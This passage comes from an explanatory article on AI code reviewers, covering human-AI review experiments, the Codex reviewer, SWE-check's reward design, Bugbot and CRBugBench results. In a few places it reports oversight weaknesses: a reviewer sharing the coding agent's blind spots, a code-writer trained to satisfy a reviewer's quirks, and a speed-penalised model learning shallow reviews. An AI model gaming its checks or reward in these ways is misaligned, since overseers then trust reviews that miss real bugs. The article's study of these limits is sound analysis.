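An issue rated "severe" was not necessarily a bug. About 78% of the issues injected into the Java programs and 64% of those injected into the Python programs concerned matters such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. The two outside developers' ratings agreed only modestly. Tufano and colleagues acknowledged that, with 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could have missed a real benefit.

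### Whether the help saves time

The developers in this experiment did not save time even when the supplied review was correct and complete, because they still had to read each comment and compare it with the code. They took about 15 minutes longer on average with either kind of supplied review, but times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements.

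Larger trials at Meta found a similar problem. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and proposes a code change to address it. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these proposals, because reviewers felt responsible for checking the proposals as well as the author's code. In a second trial, Meta showed the proposals to code authors but hid them from reviewers by default, and the slowdown disappeared. The tool proposed fixes rather than critiques, but both give reviewers more to check.

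The time saved may also be too small to matter to reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. This is only a correlation, and the people with the most to review may be the most likely to use AI.

Tufano and colleagues recommended that developers look at an automated review only after inspecting the code themselves. This would not save time, but it would keep developers searching the code on their own, which the supplied reviews seemed to discourage. They did not test the recommendation, and developers may dislike it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred an AI review supplied at the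 start to an assistant they could consult on demand. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment recorded preferences, so it does not show which arrangement finds more bugs.

### Fact-checking with evidence or with verdicts

Research outside programming gives a clearer idea of what kind of help works. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged at Google DeepMind's request whether 1,918 sentences written by its Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average person.

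The researchers first divided the work between the fact-checker and people. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. When 62% or fewer agreed, they replaced its verdict with a majority vote of several people. On the 280 sentences where this happened, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%, a difference of about 30 sentences. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

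They then gave people different parts of the fact-checker's output on these difficult sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages, shown without any conclusion, helped the most. When the fact-checker's verdict, which people did not see, was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, which was not a significant difference.

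Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so there was no clear gain overall. Showing arguments for both sides, as in a debate, neither helped nor hurt.

Overall accuracy rose from 89.3% with unassisted votes to 91.3% with majority votes by people who saw only the evidence. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because the unassisted votes were from an earlier round. In a later round, the accuracy of unassisted people had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and dividing the work between them and the fact-checker gave 90.3%. By then, the evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences. Seeing the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate.

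A typical code critique resembles this full output, since it asserts that something is wrong and gives reasons. An input that makes the program fail is closer to the quotations, because readers can run it and judge the result themselves. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to make a decision before seeing it. Those experiments support Tufano and colleagues' recommendation to inspect the code first, although the tasks were different.

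### When research strengthens a wrong belief

Checking an AI's answer can also make people more confident in its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues gave people two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Its accuracy was 75%.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after a conversation with the AI. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer. Half of them also read an argument for each of the two choices. The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but people who read them did better on the questions that the AI got wrong.

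The second study gave 106 freelancers much more time. They answered 48 questions each, and for each one they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

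After doing research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and finding a source for one of them can make the whole answer seem more reliable.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%, about the same as those with help. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few to conclude much from about unassisted research in general, but the result suggests that seeing an answer first is not always an advantage.

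These people were not experts, and the questions had only two possible answers. A code reviewer can sometimes confirm or rule out a bug by running the program, which should limit the bias. But a reviewer who reads a critique first could make a similar mistake. For instance, they could confirm two of its comments and then trust the third without checking it, or assume that a function works because the critique doesn't mention it.

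### Why the experiments disagree

The difference depends partly on whether the person or the AI was better at finding bugs. CriticGPT caught more bugs than the contractors, so adopting its comments helped them. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's reviews covered slightly fewer of the injected issues than people found alone, so there was less to gain. The complete review, which people accepted almost entirely, brought them close to finding 100% of the issues. In each case, assisted people reported roughly as many of the known problems as the person or the review would have alone, whichever was better.

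A person and an AI together can do better than either alone only if the person contributes something the AI lacks. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that the combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and usually did better than either alone when the person was stronger. Jain and colleagues deliberately made people the stronger partner by giving them only the sentences on which the AI was unreliable. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study did slightly better than GPT-4 on their own, but they lost that advantage by concentrating on the lines it had mentioned.

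Sometimes people also know things that the AI does not. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and unassisted people. They concluded that participants had probably answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. A project's maintainers could do something similar with a critic, because they know what the code is meant to do. OpenAI's contractors, by contrast, reviewed unfamiliar programs and sometimes did not know the library involved.

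The experiments also measured different things. Contractors got credit for every good comment they left in place in the editing experiment, but had to decide which of two programs worked in the contest experiment. A list of possible bugs can be a better critique than a person would have written and still leave that person unable to choose between the programs. Since RLHF depends on such choices, the contest experiment was more realistic in this respect, although its problems were far harder than most requests to ChatGPT.

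People may also search less when they are asked only for a finished review. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, a critic did help people find more planted flaws, but the participants had to list as many flaws as they could, and the summaries they checked were short enough to read in full. In a 500-line program, comments on a few lines can draw attention away from the hundreds of others.

The critics in these experiments are now old. Yang and colleagues found that the share of known bugs that the best reviewing agent caught in its first five comments rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months of 2026. If reviewers still keep most of a critic's comments, their reviews should now contain many more real bugs than the reviews by Tufano and colleagues' developers did. But a reviewer who looks only where the critic points will miss any bugs it doesn't flag, and people have less reason to keep looking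 when the critic is nearly always right. Yang and colleagues still recommended leaving the final decision on important changes to a person.

### From better reviews to a better model

OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was starting to add critics like CriticGPT to its rating process. McAleese and colleagues had not tested whether the resulting ratings would train a better model. They noted that few long-term studies of such systems track both the raters' productivity and the quality of the final model.

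False comments that raters fail to delete could do the most harm if the critic keeps repeating them. For example, CriticGPT's objection to the encryption library's name was probably mistaken. If it made the same objection to every program that used the library, and raters believed it, the reward model would learn to mark down a correct import. Unassisted raters would be more likely to make scattered mistakes, which partly cancel out over many ratings.

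## Trained reviewers for whole pull requests

CriticGPT reviewed short answers to a single request, mostly in Python, with all the code in one block. A pull request can change many files in a project that has thousands, and its correctness may depend on code it doesn't change.

Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives an example from the source code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Part of Codex sends out a notification called `rawResponseItem/completed`. Suppose somebody changes the name while tidying up:

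```
-RawResponseItemCompleted => "rawResponseItem/completed"
+RawResponseItemCompleted => "rawResponseItem/done"
```

The program still compiles, and the new line looks correct. But another service, Codex Cloud, waits for the notification under its old name and would stop receiving it. A reviewer that sees only the diff (the lines added and removed) could find this bug only by guessing.

### The Codex reviewer

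OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for software work released in September 2025, to review whole pull requests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the model compares the stated purpose of a pull request with what the changes do, searches the rest of the project for code they affect, and can run the program and its tests.

Trębacz and colleagues, who described the work that December, acknowledged CriticGPT as an influence but considered it unsuitable for practical use. Most earlier attempts at automated review supplied only the diff, sometimes with a little surrounding code. This is fast, but it hides how a change interacts with the rest of the project. When the team gave GPT-5 the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Access can help with both because searching the repository can reveal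 a broken dependency or show that a suspicion is unfounded.

Further training was meant mainly to improve precision. OpenAI had experienced software engineers judge comments on recent commits to popular open-source projects. GPT-5-Codex's comments were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant than those of GPT-5 given a default prompt and only the diff. GPT-5 also found many important problems, but it raised many false alarms. The two reviewers differed in training, instructions and repository access, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, though the team found that training helped even when the reviewer had repository access.

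Trębacz said in a talk that even experienced engineers found the comments hard to judge because they had not written the code and did not have to maintain it. Trębacz had also dismissed several comments on more familiar code, then found after an hour's investigation that the reviewer was right. Quick human judgments may therefore overstate how many comments are wrong.

CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared GPT-5 with the newer GPT-5-Codex inside its own product. GPT-5-Codex wrote about 32% fewer comments, and its precision was about 35% higher, which implies that it wrote far fewer false comments but only about 8% fewer correct ones. If half of GPT-5's comments were correct, for example, GPT-5-Codex would have written about 22 false comments for every 50 from GPT-5. GPT-5-Codex was hardly better at finding difficult bugs. It passed 64% of a set of 25 hard cases and GPT-5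 passed 60%, a difference equivalent to one case.

According to an OpenAI customer story, the software company Datadog had Codex review old pull requests that had passed human review and later led to incidents. In more than ten cases, about 22% of the incidents examined, Datadog's engineers said Codex's comments would have made a difference. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so they may have overestimated how much a vague warning would have helped. The test also covered only harmful changes, so it doesn't show how often Codex would have objected to harmless ones.

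### Why the training checker is a different model

OpenAI also uses automated checks when it trains models to write code, but Trębacz and colleagues decided not to use the same reviewer for both jobs. Apart from the different tolerance for false alarms, the main reason is that the reviewer has different information in each job.

A checker used in training can have access to extra details about the task, such as the exact requirements the developers wrote, so it can flag any program that departs from them. A reviewer of real pull requests often has to infer what the author wanted from a short description and the existing code. Suppose a function returns its results in an unusual order. The checker can confidently mark the program wrong if the training task specifies a different order, but if a pull request's description doesn't mention order, the reviewer can only guess whether the author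 chose it deliberately.

A single model used as both a reviewer and a training signal could fail at both jobs. Its reviews would enforce requirements that nobody had set. Training against it would teach the code-writing model to satisfy the reviewer's particular preferences, and the resulting code might be harder to review.

### When the reviewer wrote the code

By October 2025, Codex was reviewing OpenAI's own pull requests and more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Codex also writes many of the changes it reviews. Because the same underlying model does both tasks, a misunderstanding that causes a bug might also prevent the reviewer from noticing it.

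Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs of this in how people responded. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely in its cloud version. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests by people. The team concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both, but acknowledged that the two sets may differ in other ways.

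These company figures are reassuring about the comments the reviewer makes. They give little information about bugs that both the agent and the reviewer miss, because those bugs produce no comments and leave both percentages unchanged. To detect them, OpenAI would need an independent list of the mistakes in Codex's code.

One experiment tested how the amount of reasoning affected GPT-5.1-Codex's ability to find known problems in OpenAI's code. An earlier reviewer had found these problems, and the authors had confirmed them. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the newer model found a large share of the serious problems. More reasoning mostly reduced false alarms. But at every token budget, the model found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and a smaller budget hurt its performance more on Codex-written code.

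One explanation is that a model has more trouble finding its own mistakes, but Codex's bugs may instead be subtler or more complicated. The recovery rates are probably too high for both kinds of code, because the test included only problems that an earlier Codex reviewer had already found.

OpenAI also reported that more than 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive, and that fewer merged pull requests needed later bug fixes. Neither observation came from a controlled comparison. Trębacz and colleagues warned that teams were starting to rely on the reviewer and could mistake a review without comments for proof that the code is safe.

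### SWE-check, a small model for one task

The Codex reviewer is part of a large general programming model. Cognition, the company behind the code editor Windsurf, wanted something faster and cheaper, so it worked with Applied Compute to train a smaller open model solely to find bugs. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, and Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026) adds details. The two companies made all the measurements themselves.

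When a programmer presses a keyboard shortcut, SWE-check lists the bugs that the latest changes seem to introduce and proposes a fix for each. Cognition first tried existing models for this, but only Claude Opus 4.6 met the company's standard, and it was too slow and expensive to run on demand.

The training data came from public repositories and matched commits to the bugs that later pull requests fixed. In one example, from a project called goose, the program locked a list of extensions to prevent changes, then waited for each extension in turn to respond. It held the lock until the function it was waiting for finished, but that function could request the same lock, leaving each waiting for the other forever. The eventual fix copied the extensions' names and released the lock before contacting any of them.

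During training, the model worked in a copy of the project as it stood at the faulty commit, with the same tools as in Windsurf. Cognition's staff tried each version in their own work. They noticed that one version kept reporting bugs it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition, but it had no efficient tool for doing so. The companies added tools for finding definitions and references, both in Windsurf and in the training setup, and trained the model again.

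### A reward that balances finding bugs and staying quiet

For each commit, the training program compared the model's reports with the known bugs and calculated precision, *P*, and recall, *R*. It then combined them:

```
reward = 0.5 × P + R
```

If a commit has two known bugs and the model reports four, only one of which is a known bug, precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5 and the reward is 0.625. If it reports only the correct one, the reward rises to 1. If a commit has no known bugs, the model gets the maximum reward of 1.5 for reporting nothing and 0 for reporting anything. It also gets 0 for reporting nothing when a commit has a known bug, or for combining two separate problems in one report.

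Suppose the model identifies one possible bug, and the commit contains either only that bug or no bug. The model gets a reward of 1.5 for reporting the bug if it is real, or for reporting nothing if it isn't, so reporting has the higher expected reward when the bug is more than 50% likely to be real. But a commit counts as "clean" if nobody has traced a bug to it, so the model loses the whole reward if it reports a real but unrecorded bug in one.

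The companies derived the reward from a measure of performance over many commits, the F-score:

```
F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)
```

Here *P* and *R* are averages over all the commits. Early versions set β to 1, which weights precision and recall equally, and flagged many harmless changes, so the companies lowered β to 0.5 to emphasise precision. But reinforcement learning needs a separate reward for every review, and averaging the F-scores of individual reviews doesn't give the F-score of the averages. The companies therefore replaced the F-score with a linear approximation around the model's starting performance and used its slopes to set the weights in the reward.

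It may seem odd that a measure meant to emphasise precision led to a reward that gives recall twice the weight. Differentiating the F-score explains it:

```
weight of precision / weight of recall = (R / (β × P))²
```

If the companies used this formula directly, a ratio of one half with β at 0.5 means the model's starting recall was about 35% of its precision, as it would be with a recall of 20% and a precision of 57%. Finding more bugs was then the quickest way to improve the overall score. With β at 1, the same starting point would have given recall eight times the weight of precision, which fits the many false alarms from the early versions.

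### Training for speed

After this main stage of training, the companies added a penalty for slow reviews. They based it on how long Cognition's staff waited after starting an early version of the reviewer before doing something else. Applied Compute's chart of 538 uses shows that people moved on within 10 seconds in about 60% of them and waited more than two minutes in only 5%. The penalty rose with the share of people who would have moved on before the review finished.

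The second stage taught the model to write fewer unnecessary tokens and to use several tools at once. At first the model became faster with almost no loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point accuracy fell noticeably. The companies also tried applying this stage's penalty from the start, but the model then tended to learn quick, shallow reviews that missed real bugs, and it didn't develop the skill of the two-stage version.

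Feng and colleagues tested the final model on two sets of bugs. The first came from the same collection as the training data, but the model had not trained on those examples. On this set, training reduced the gap in F1 (the F-score with β at 1) between the small model and Opus 4.6 from 0.09 to 0. On the second set, which came from Cognition's own code, training narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.29, or by about two-fifths.

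Training carried over to unfamiliar code. If Opus 4.6's scores were the same in both comparisons, SWE-check gained 0.20 on Cognition's code, compared with 0.09 on the familiar data. It still trails Opus 4.6 by a large margin on Cognition's code because the untrained model started far behind. The initial gap on public code may have been small because of the test itself. If the list of known bugs is incomplete, a strong model loses points for finding real bugs missing from it, which brings its score closer to a weak model's.

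SWE-check runs in about a tenth of the time the leading general models take, and Cognition planned to offer it free. Speed and price may matter more than a gap in F1 to a programmer who wants a check every few minutes. A programmer working on an unusual private codebase has less reason to assume that SWE-check is as good as Opus 4.6.

### Bugbot's move to an in-house model

In June 2026, Cursor announced that its own model, Composer 2.5, now powered Bugbot, which programmers can also run before they share their changes. According to Cursor's accompanying changelog, the average review took about 90 seconds instead of five minutes, cost about 22% less and found 0.62 bugs instead of 0.56. Smale, Volkov and Zhao (2026), in *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper*, credited Composer 2.5 and improvements to the surrounding software for the better performance.

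That means about 60 more reported bugs per 1,000 reviews. The announcement gives no separate figures for how many of these additional bugs were real or how many of them programmers fixed. It also doesn't separate the model's contribution from that of the other software changes.

Composer 2.5 is a general programming model rather than a dedicated critic, so Bugbot's improvement is not evidence for training on code review alone. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 placed third behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent coding benchmarks. Bugbot's improvement is evidence that a somewhat weaker general model can review code well at lower cost, and that a company can benefit from training the model and the review software to work together.

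Zhao compared six products on public repositories by resolution rate, the share of a product's reports that programmers address before merging. Zhao used a language model to decide whether each report had led to a fix. Bugbot had the highest rate at 78%, followed by Greptile at 63.49%, CodeRabbit at 48.96%, GitHub Copilot at 46.69%, Codex at 45.07% and Gemini Code Assist at 30.93%.

One reason for caution is that Cursor made the comparison and its own product came first. Each product also reviewed a different set of pull requests, and the six products may have different users. Zhao treated unresolved comments as false positives, although programmers also leave valid comments unresolved. OpenAI's own rate for Codex was 52.7%, higher than Cursor's figure, but it comes from OpenAI's staff reviewing code with their company's product.

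### How often open-source projects adopt AI suggestions

An independent study found much lower acceptance than either company did, though it used a narrower measure. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, with data up to November 2025. They looked at comments that included replacement code the pull request's author could apply directly. They counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit changed the same line to something closer to the suggested code than to the original, and that change survived in the merged version.

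Projects adopted 16.6% of the AI agents' suggestions and 56.5% of the human reviewers' suggestions. The gap was similar for suggestions about defects, at 16.7% and 53.7%. But the agents made far more suggestions, 88,011 compared with 25,673. Multiplying these totals by the adoption rates gives about 14,600 adopted suggestions from agents and 14,500 from people. Projects did not adopt the remaining suggestions, about 73,000 from agents and 11,000 from people.

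The difference was even larger for defects. Agents made 33,019 suggestions about defects, and projects adopted about 5,500 of them. People made only 616 that included replacement code, and projects adopted about 330. Human reviewers often ask questions or describe a problem without writing the fix, so these figures understate how many defects they caught.

Zhong and colleagues also examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect, and 16.4% were unnecessary or addressed a problem the code already handled. In another 24.0%, the programmer fixed the problem differently, so the comment was useful even though the suggested code was not. Most comments by AI agents received no reply, and programmers may have ignored those for different reasons.

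Few of Bugbot's comments count towards this result, because the adoption rate covers only comments with replacement code. About 86% of Cursor's sampled comments pointed out a weakness without proposing a change, compared with about 5% for AI agents overall. The 16.6% and Bugbot's 78% therefore measure different behaviour by mostly different products. The study also predates the models that companies introduced in 2026.

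### CRBugBench and the progress of general models

CRBugBench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, measures how many bugs general models miss as reviewers, which none of these acceptance rates shows. It contains 1,000 reviews from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private repositories at one large company.

The bugs come from the projects' own history. For half of the bugs in the public set, a human reviewer pointed out the problem and the author fixed it before merging. The others escaped review and were reported and fixed later. For these, the researchers traced the lines changed by the fix to the pull request that had last edited them, then used a language model to discard cases where that pull request had not caused the bug. A manual check of 40 tasks found that 37 were valid.

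A model under test gets the repository as it was at the time, without later history. It also gets the pull request's title and description, but no hint that there is a bug. Three language models then vote on whether any of its ranked findings matches the known bug.

The table shows results for six of the ten models on the public set, averaged over its two halves.

| Model | Known bug in first comment | Known bug in first five comments | Comments per review | Cost per review | Minutes per review |
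|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 71.9% | 6.3 | $2.97 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 58% | 2.8 | $1.76 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 47.7% | 2.3 | $1.22 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 37% | 57% | 3.1 | $1.77 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 37% | 56% | 3.1 | $0.62 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 44% | 3.1 | $0.13 | 5 |

Opus 5 found 24 percentage points more of the bugs in its first five comments than Opus 4.6 had five months earlier. Part of this improvement came from writing more comments, since Opus 4.6 usually wrote only two or three. If only each model's first comment is counted, the improvement was six points.

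Instructions could produce some of the same gain. When Yang and colleagues asked Opus 4.8 for more comprehensive findings, it wrote 4.7 comments per review instead of 2.8, and its recall within five comments rose from 58% to 64%, while the cost rose by about 10%. The same request did not help Opus 5, which already reported many findings.

CRBugBench does not measure false alarms. When allowed ten comments per review, Opus 5 found 77% of the known bugs, but only about one in eight of its comments matched one, compared with about one in five for Opus 4.6. The other comments could be nitpicks, hallucinated bugs or real bugs that nobody had recorded. Paina and colleagues' results suggest that many are real bugs. But the benchmark cannot show whether Opus 5 invents more problems than Opus 4.6, which a company choosing a reviewer for its programmers would need to know.

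Yang and colleagues estimate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. They added the half that human reviewers had caught before merging to the bugs that Opus 5 found among the rest. The estimate assumes that people would search just as carefully with Opus 5's comments in front of them, but the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment searched less carefully when they were given review comments.

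### Why private code is harder

Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on the private repositories. These average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the public ones. Only 22.8% of their bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public repositories, and this difference accounts for about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have learned about the public projects during their original training, which they could not have done for the private ones.

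Repository access alone does not solve this. Across the six leading models, reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews, commented on it in 80.2%, and identified the bug in only 56.2%. Most failures came from misunderstanding what the code in that file did.

Some reviewers also trusted the author too much. In one pull request to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition was meant to do. The condition did not do this, but every model accepted it as correct. Running the code can expose such a mistake, but the models ran code in only about 8% of their steps. In one case, Opus 5 installed the development tools for a Windows program and built a small test to prove that a required file was missing from the finished product.

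Written rules can supply some of the missing knowledge without further training. In the example of the renamed notification, Codex's repository has a rule that warns reviewers about changes to names beginning with `rawResponseItem/`. In OpenAI's own test on a set of known violations and harmless changes, Codex reported 98% of the required findings with such rules and 58.3% without them. The rules described the kinds of problem the test covered. Srikanth warned that broad rules could easily produce noise and advised teams to write a few narrow ones that also describe what is allowed.

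Bugbot derives similar rules from programmers' reactions and replies to its comments, and from problems that it missed but human reviewers raised. It tries out candidate rules on new pull requests and drops those that get consistently negative responses. This lets a general model adapt to one project, whereas SWE-check's training has to serve every project.

### When special training beats a stronger model

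No published test has run SWE-check, Bugbot and the Codex reviewer on the same pull requests as Opus 5, but the available figures show where each approach has an advantage. The companies behind the first three reviewers in the table reported their own figures.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Cost and speed | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex reviewer, trained within a large model | Fewer wrong or minor comments than GPT-5 with only the diff | Finds many known bugs on a small budget | Useful comments on about 22% of Datadog's incidents |
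| SWE-check, a small specialist | Equal to Opus 4.6 in F1 on familiar data | About ten times faster than leading models | 0.29 behind Opus 4.6 in F1 |
| Bugbot with Composer 2.5, an in-house general model | 10% more reported bugs than before | 22% cheaper, about 90 seconds | – |
| Opus 5, a general model with instructions | 71.9% of known bugs in five comments | $2.97 and about 10 minutes | Drop of up to 25.5% on private code among four models tested |

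A specialist has the clearest advantage when people want an answer while they are still writing code. Opus 4.6 took about five minutes per review in CRBugBench, and very few of Cognition's staff waited even two minutes. A programmer who asked Opus 5 for 20 reviews a day would spend about $59 at the benchmark's prices. Ten minutes and three dollars matter much less for a pull request that will wait hours for a colleague's approval, particularly if a missed bug would be expensive.

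The advantage may not last long, because general models are also getting cheaper. In CRBugBench, GPT-5.6-luna found more of the known bugs than Opus 4.6, slightly faster and at about half the cost. Cognition had aimed for Opus 4.6's accuracy because no cheaper model was good enough at the time. A specialized model has to stay ahead of these small general models as well as the most capable ones. But GPT-5.6-luna takes almost four minutes per review, which would still be too slow for most people who press a key and wait.

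McAleese and colleagues estimated that matching the gain from critic training would take about 30 times as much pre-training compute, but this doesn't settle the choice because the estimate applied to inserted bugs like those in the training data. SWE-check also did better on familiar data, where it matched a much more expensive model, but it fell well short of that model on Cognition's own code. A company with enough recorded bugs could train a reviewer on them, but it would have to repeat the training as its code changed and better base models appeared.

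OpenAI avoids part of this trade-off by including review in the training of its main programming model, so each new version of Codex can benefit from both general progress and practice in reviewing. The drawback is that the agent and its reviewer are the same model. A company worried that the reviewer will miss errors because it makes the same mistakes as the agent might prefer a separately trained reviewer for code that Codex wrote, even if that reviewer found fewer bugs overall.
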